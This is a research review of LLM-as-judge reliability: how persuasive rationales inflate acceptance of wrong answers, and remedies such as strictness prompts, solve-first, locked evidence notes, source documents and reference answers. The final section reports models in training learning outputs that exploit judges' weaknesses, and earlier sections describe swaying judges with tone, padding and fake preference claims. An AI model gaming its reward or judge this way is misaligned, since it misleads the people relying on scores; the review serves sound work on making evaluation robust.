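If a judge only has to decide whether a final answer is right, the safest default is to leave the rationale out and give the judge source material or a reliable reference answer. Telling a judge to be careful mostly makes it stricter, which offsets some of the leniency that rationales cause but does little to help it tell right answers from wrong ones. Showing the rationale is easier to justify when the judge has to grade the reasoning, or when the rationale contains claims the judge can check.

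### Five prompts that ask the judge to be careful

Cai and colleagues tested five remedies on ten of their image judges. Each remedy was a single sentence added to the instructions. The table shows the average results when judges were given persuasive explanations. The last two columns are calculated from the average acceptance rates.

| Condition | Wrong answers accepted | Right answers accepted | d' | c |
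|---|---|---|---|---|
| No explanation | 59.8% | 77.5% | 0.51 | −0.50 |
| Explanation, no remedy | 75.6% | 88.7% | 0.52 | −0.95 |
| Be conservative in accepting the answer | 69.6% | 85.7% | 0.55 | −0.79 |
| Work out your own answer first | 72.5% | 86.7% | 0.51 | −0.86 |
| Warning that the explanation may bias you | 74.7% | 88.3% | 0.53 | −0.93 |
| Warning that the explanation may be persuasive | 74.8% | 88.8% | 0.55 | −0.94 |
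| Summarise the explanation first | 75.8% | 88.2% | 0.49 | −0.94 |

The paper reports that the conservative instruction raised the judges' rejection of wrong answers from 24.4% to 30.4%, and solving the problem first raised it to 27.5%. These are relative increases of 25% and 13%. Judges who saw no explanation rejected 40.2% of wrong answers, more than with any of the prompts, but they also rejected more right answers.

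Discriminability (d') stayed close to 0.5 throughout, so the two stronger remedies worked mainly by making judges stricter. The paper also credits them with raising acceptance of right answers by 11% and 12%, but the baseline for those figures is judging with no explanation. The explanations caused the rise, and the remedies reversed part of it.

The conservative instruction had its largest effect on Gemma 3-12B, whose rejection of wrong answers rose by 22.7 points. Its acceptance of right answers fell from 90% to 75%, and its d' stayed at 0.64. InternVL3.5-8B's rejection of wrong answers fell by 1.0 point. Two Gemma models account for nearly three-quarters of the average gain, and the other eight judges gained about two points on average.

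Solving the question first may have helped the judges that were good at solving. Gemini 3 Flash, which answered the most questions correctly on its own, accepted 63% of wrong answers instead of 69%, and still accepted about 95% of right ones. Gemma 3-4B, which answered the fewest correctly, accepted fewer right answers as well as fewer wrong ones. GPT-5.4 mini rejected only about one percentage point more of the wrong answers, perhaps because it had written the candidate answers and repeated its own mistakes.

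Greater strictness can still be useful if accepting a wrong answer has serious consequences. But telling a judge to "be conservative" is a crude way to get it, since nobody can predict how much stricter a given judge will become. It is more reliable to collect graded ratings and choose the cut-off using a sample of answers already known to be right or wrong. With plain justifications, JUPE's 14 judges accepted 70% of wrong answers on average but called only 41% "definitely correct". Accepting only answers with the top rating would have excluded many of these wrong answers, along with some right ones.

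Hwang and colleagues found that some prompts reduced the effect of persuasive wording on grades for written mathematics too, but much of the effect remained.

### Solving and reasoning before the verdict

The solve-first prompt on JUPE was a weak version of having the judge solve the problem first, because the judge could see the candidate answer and its explanation while working. Zhou's mathematics judge accepted almost no wrong answers once it had to commit to its own answer before using the candidate's. A developer can enforce this order by having the judge solve the problem in a separate conversation.

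A judge that accepts only answers matching its own will reject every right answer it could not find itself. JUPE's judges solved only about half of the main questions, so this rule would have made many of them far too strict. It is better to treat a mismatch as a reason to look again, or to send the item to a stronger judge or a person.

Having the judge reason before it gives a verdict is a broader remedy, and its results vary by task. In *Explicit Reasoning Makes Better Judges*, Jayarao, Gupta and colleagues (2025) tested small Qwen 3 models on RewardBench, where a judge picks the better of two responses. Reasoning raised the 4-billion-parameter model's average accuracy from 79% to 90% and used 1.8 times as much computation. Seven worked examples added 4.5 points and used about eight times as much computation, while a reference answer from Claude Sonnet 3.5 added about 6 points and used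 1.4 times as much.

The reasoning judge was also harder to sway. When the prompt included a claim that 90% of people preferred one response, its verdicts were 92% consistent, compared with 87% without reasoning. That claim resembles a rationale's conclusion without its reasons, but the study did not test rationales themselves. Even with reasoning, the smallest model, with 0.6 billion parameters, did slightly worse than guessing on difficult chat comparisons and safety questions.

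On JUPE, reasoning before the verdict did not clearly help. Six open judges rated answers on the four-label scale, which Cai and colleagues converted to percentages. With plain justifications, right answers scored 13.7 points above wrong ones when the judges gave an immediate verdict, and 12.2 points above when they reasoned first. On a scale from 0 to 3, the gap was about two points wider with reasoning. Reasoning probably helps most when the judge can work out something it would otherwise miss, as in mathematics or code, but it can't supply a detail the judge has failed to see in an image.

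### Locking the evidence before the verdict

Tapwal and colleagues propose a procedure called Proof-Before-Preference, which makes the judge record its evidence before it states a preference. For two summaries of a document, it has three steps:

1. The judge writes notes on the accuracy, completeness, conciseness and fluency of each summary. Every note must quote or point to a passage in the document or the summaries. The judge gives no scores or verdict yet, and cannot change the notes later.
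2. Using only these notes, it scores each summary from 0 to 5 on each criterion.
3. It adds up the scores, ranks the summaries and justifies the result in one sentence that refers to the notes.

The researchers compared this with a basic prompt and with a prompt that named the same four criteria but didn't lock the notes. Most tests used paraphrases of the same summary, so a tie was usually the right verdict.

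| Test | Basic prompt | Criteria only | Proof-Before-Preference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Calls a tie when there are no labels | Almost never | 71–84% | 82–94% |
| Changes its verdict when told the labels were wrong | 76–85% | 76–82% | 5–22% |
| Verdicts moved by padding one summary with redundant text | 4–11% | 9–14% | 0–2% |
| Verdicts moved by an assertive tone | 4–11% | 8–14% | 0–2% |

Giving the judges criteria alone made them easier to sway with padding and tone, perhaps because headings such as "completeness" let them reward length. The locked notes appear to matter more than the list of criteria.

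These results show that the judge's verdicts are stable, but not that it can tell the better candidate from the worse. A judge that called every pair a tie would get a perfect score on all four tests, and Tapwal and colleagues acknowledge that their procedure produces more ties when candidates are nearly equal. The experiment also used labels and changes of style instead of arguments, so it cannot show whether locked notes help a judge use a good rationale or resist a bad one.

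A developer can have the judge record its notes and a first verdict on the answer before it sees the rationale, then count how often the rationale changes the verdict. This order seems to offer little protection by itself, since 76–85% of verdicts changed after a correction. It would also be sensible to let the rationale change the verdict only if the judge confirms a specific claim in it that bears on the answer.

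To apply this rule, the judge would list the rationale's main claims, mark each as confirmed, contradicted or impossible to check, and cite the evidence. It should treat a claim it can't check as no evidence either way. In the restaurant study, some judges rejected good recommendations because the reviews didn't confirm the assistant's claims.

*The Anatomy of a Blind Spot* (Kumar, Pothuneedi and Bandak, 2026) indirectly supports requiring such pointers. It tested a judge that looked for errors in answers based on retrieved documents. When the judge had to cite a numbered source sentence for every alleged error, its false alarms fell from 3.36 to 2.88 per error-free answer, and the share of real errors it found fell by only half a percentage point. This was a single run on 166 answers. Asking for a summary first is less promising. In another of the paper's tests, accuracy fell from 70.0%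 to 66.5% when the judge restated the source before judging, and summarising the explanation also failed to help on JUPE.

### Evidence in place of a rationale

Kumar and colleagues give an example in which a judge needed to see the source, and no defence of the answer could have replaced it. A user asked what it typically costs to add a storey to a home, and a system with three retrieved passages replied that the passages did not contain enough information. A judge that saw only this answer found nothing wrong with it in three attempts. Once it could read the passages, it pointed to the range they gave, $100 to $300 per square foot.

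On 1,100 factual claims, three judges had balanced accuracies of 57% to 59% without the source document and 78% to 80% with it. Supplying the document helped much more than paying for a better judge, even though the most expensive judge cost 10 to 17 times as much as the cheapest. A judge may not need the whole document. In the 166-answer test, the judge found 91% of errors when shown only the three source sentences closest to each claim, about 11% of the text, and 93% when shown the full source. False alarms were slightly more frequent with the shorter text.

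Giving the judge the relevant document matters more than limiting how many documents it sees. Giving it a document from another item raised its false alarms from 12.4 to 20.9 per error-free answer. Mixing the right document with up to ten irrelevant ones lowered the share of errors it found by only two to five percentage points.

A reference answer can replace the source when there is only one right answer. On short factual questions, a judge's balanced accuracy was 65% with neither the relevant knowledge nor the reference answer, 85% with the knowledge and 92% with the reference answer. On news summaries, the reference did not help. Balanced accuracy was 57% with neither the article nor a reference, 77% with the article, 55% with a human-written reference summary and 62% with both. The judge seems to have treated the reference as a list of everything a summary may say, so it flagged accurate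 sentences that the reference left out.

Reference solutions for multi-step tasks raise a similar concern. *AgentJudgeBench* (Verma, Saha and colleagues, 2026) had six judges score sequences of software calls that an AI agent planned to make, and compared their scores with a program's. Seeing a correct sequence improved agreement with the program for QwQ-32B and GPT-OSS-120B, but lowered it by 3.9 points for Gemini 2.5 Pro and 1.5 for GPT-5.4. Verma and colleagues conclude that these last two judges followed the reference too rigidly and penalised other valid orders.

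Their results don't establish that explanation. The program also marks the order against the reference, so a judge that copied the reference should have agreed with the program more. In a further test, the researchers gave Gemini a reference from an unrelated task. If Gemini was following the reference closely, its agreement with the program should have fallen sharply. Instead, agreement was the same as with the correct reference on medium and hard tasks, and higher on easy ones.

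The prompts also differed in leniency, because the version without a reference made full marks the default. Changing that default to half marks on hard tasks raised agreement by 5.6 points on answers from the weakest model, but by only 0.4 on those from Llama 3.3 70B. As with the conservative instruction, how much a stricter prompt helps depends on how many answers are wrong.

### When a model revises its answer on the judge's advice

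A poorly informed judge can do more damage when another model acts on its comments. Kumar and colleagues had models revise their answers once after feedback from Gemini 2.5 Flash. The informed judge saw everything the answer had to respect. The uninformed judge saw only the answer, or the question and answer in the case of HaluEval. Automatic checks gave these results:

| Feedback | IFEval: instructions met | HaluEval: correct answers | GSM8K: correct solutions |
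|---|---|---|---|
| Before revision | 84% | 77% | 88% |
| Uninformed judge | 70% | 73% | 85% |
| Informed judge | 88% | 78% | 86% |
| "Revise", with no comments | 87% | 74% | 69% |
| Results of an automatic check | 90% | 81% | 91% |

On IFEval, a test of instruction-following, comments from the uninformed judge led the models to fix 90 failures but violate 331 instructions they had previously followed. When told only to revise, they fixed 98 and violated 56. The comments did about as much harm when the judge saw the user's general request but not the detailed requirements, which could realistically happen if those requirements are in a hidden system prompt.

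The benefit of informed feedback is less certain. It barely beat a plain request to revise on IFEval, and it slightly lowered the score on GSM8K. When Claude Haiku 4.5 was the informed judge, scores rose on all three tests, by 6 to 16 points. Access to the facts therefore helps only if the judge's complaints are accurate, so a developer should check them before letting a model act on them.

### Combining remedies

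Combining several remedies for bias is not always better than using one. *Judging the Judges* (Soumik, 2026) compared ways of reducing bias in five judges that chose between two responses. On MT-Bench, a set of ordinary conversations with human preferences, the strongest combination used a rubric, step-by-step reasoning, and two runs of each comparison with the responses in opposite orders. If the two verdicts disagreed, the result was a tie.

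This raised agreement with people from 58.0% to 69.5% for Claude Sonnet 4 and from 63.5% to 71.0% for Gemini 2.5 Flash, but made no significant difference for Gemini 2.5 Pro or GPT-4o. On LLMBar, where one response is clearly better but the other is superficially appealing, the same combination lowered Llama 3.3 70B's accuracy from 66.5% to 53.5%. Declaring a tie on that test discards a correct verdict. Reasoning alone was safer there. It raised Claude's accuracy from 74% to 87% and did not lower any judge's accuracy.

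Soumik also found that four of the five judges preferred text with headings and bullet points to plain prose with the same content, choosing the formatted version in 73% to 97% of a sample of pairs, compared with 57% for two human raters. If a judge compares answers that come with rationales, it makes sense to put them all in the same plain format first.

### Grading the final answer

When a trustworthy reference exists and only one answer is right, the judge should see the question, the reference and the final answer. If the answer is a number or a multiple-choice option, a program can compare it with the reference. Without a reference, the judge should see the image, document or data that the answer depends on, and should attempt the question separately if it can solve it.

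The judge should not see the rationale unless a test on similar answers shows that seeing it raises d'. The test needs to include wrong answers from the strongest model the judge will assess, because strong models' reasoning misled even GPT-4o and Claude in experiments by Tu and colleagues. An exception is a rationale that reports something the judge can't otherwise know, such as why an agent clicked on a button. Even then, it is better to give the judge the relevant facts with their sources than a finished argument that the agent succeeded.

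### Grading the reasoning

A judge has to see the reasoning to grade it, but it can score the answer and the argument separately. It should score the answer first, before seeing the reasoning, and then go through the steps, quoting each one it accepts or rejects. That way, a neat argument can't raise the score of a wrong answer, and the judge can record that a correct answer has a faulty proof.

A reference solution helps the judge identify missing steps, but the instructions should say that other valid methods deserve full marks. The judge should not see who wrote the reasoning. Occasionally planting a few errors in sound arguments is also useful for checking that the judge is reading the steps.

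### Producing a training reward

Training puts the most pressure on a judge, because the model learns whatever earns a high score. For tasks with checkable answers, the main reward should come from the check, and the judge should see as little persuasive text as possible. In evaluation, the experiments in *Revealing Behavioral Plasticity in Large Language Models* (2026) similarly show the judge only a summary of a reasoning model's response. The paper warns that weak judges may accept very long wrong responses during training and so reward the model for writing them.

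If the reasoning should also earn a reward, *CoRA* (2026) offers one way to score it separately from the answer. Its reward combines whether the answer is correct, how well the rationale supports it, and the model's confidence. The judge of the rationale doesn't see the correct answer, so it assesses only whether the rationale supports the answer the model gave. Correctness needs its own check because a rationale can support a wrong answer well.

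A judge that reasons can still be fooled. In *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training* (2026), models trained with such judges learned to write outputs that exploit judges' weaknesses. These outputs also scored highly with a stronger judge and on Arena-Hard, a common benchmark. The paper recommends training judges against such attacks, updating their prompts and using several judges.

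Training a judge to resist misleading rationales would require sound rationales for right answers as well as convincing ones for wrong answers. Otherwise the judge could do well in training by distrusting every rationale, which would only make it stricter. The wrong answers should also come from recent versions of the model the judge is used to train, because that model's way of persuading the judge will change as it learns.
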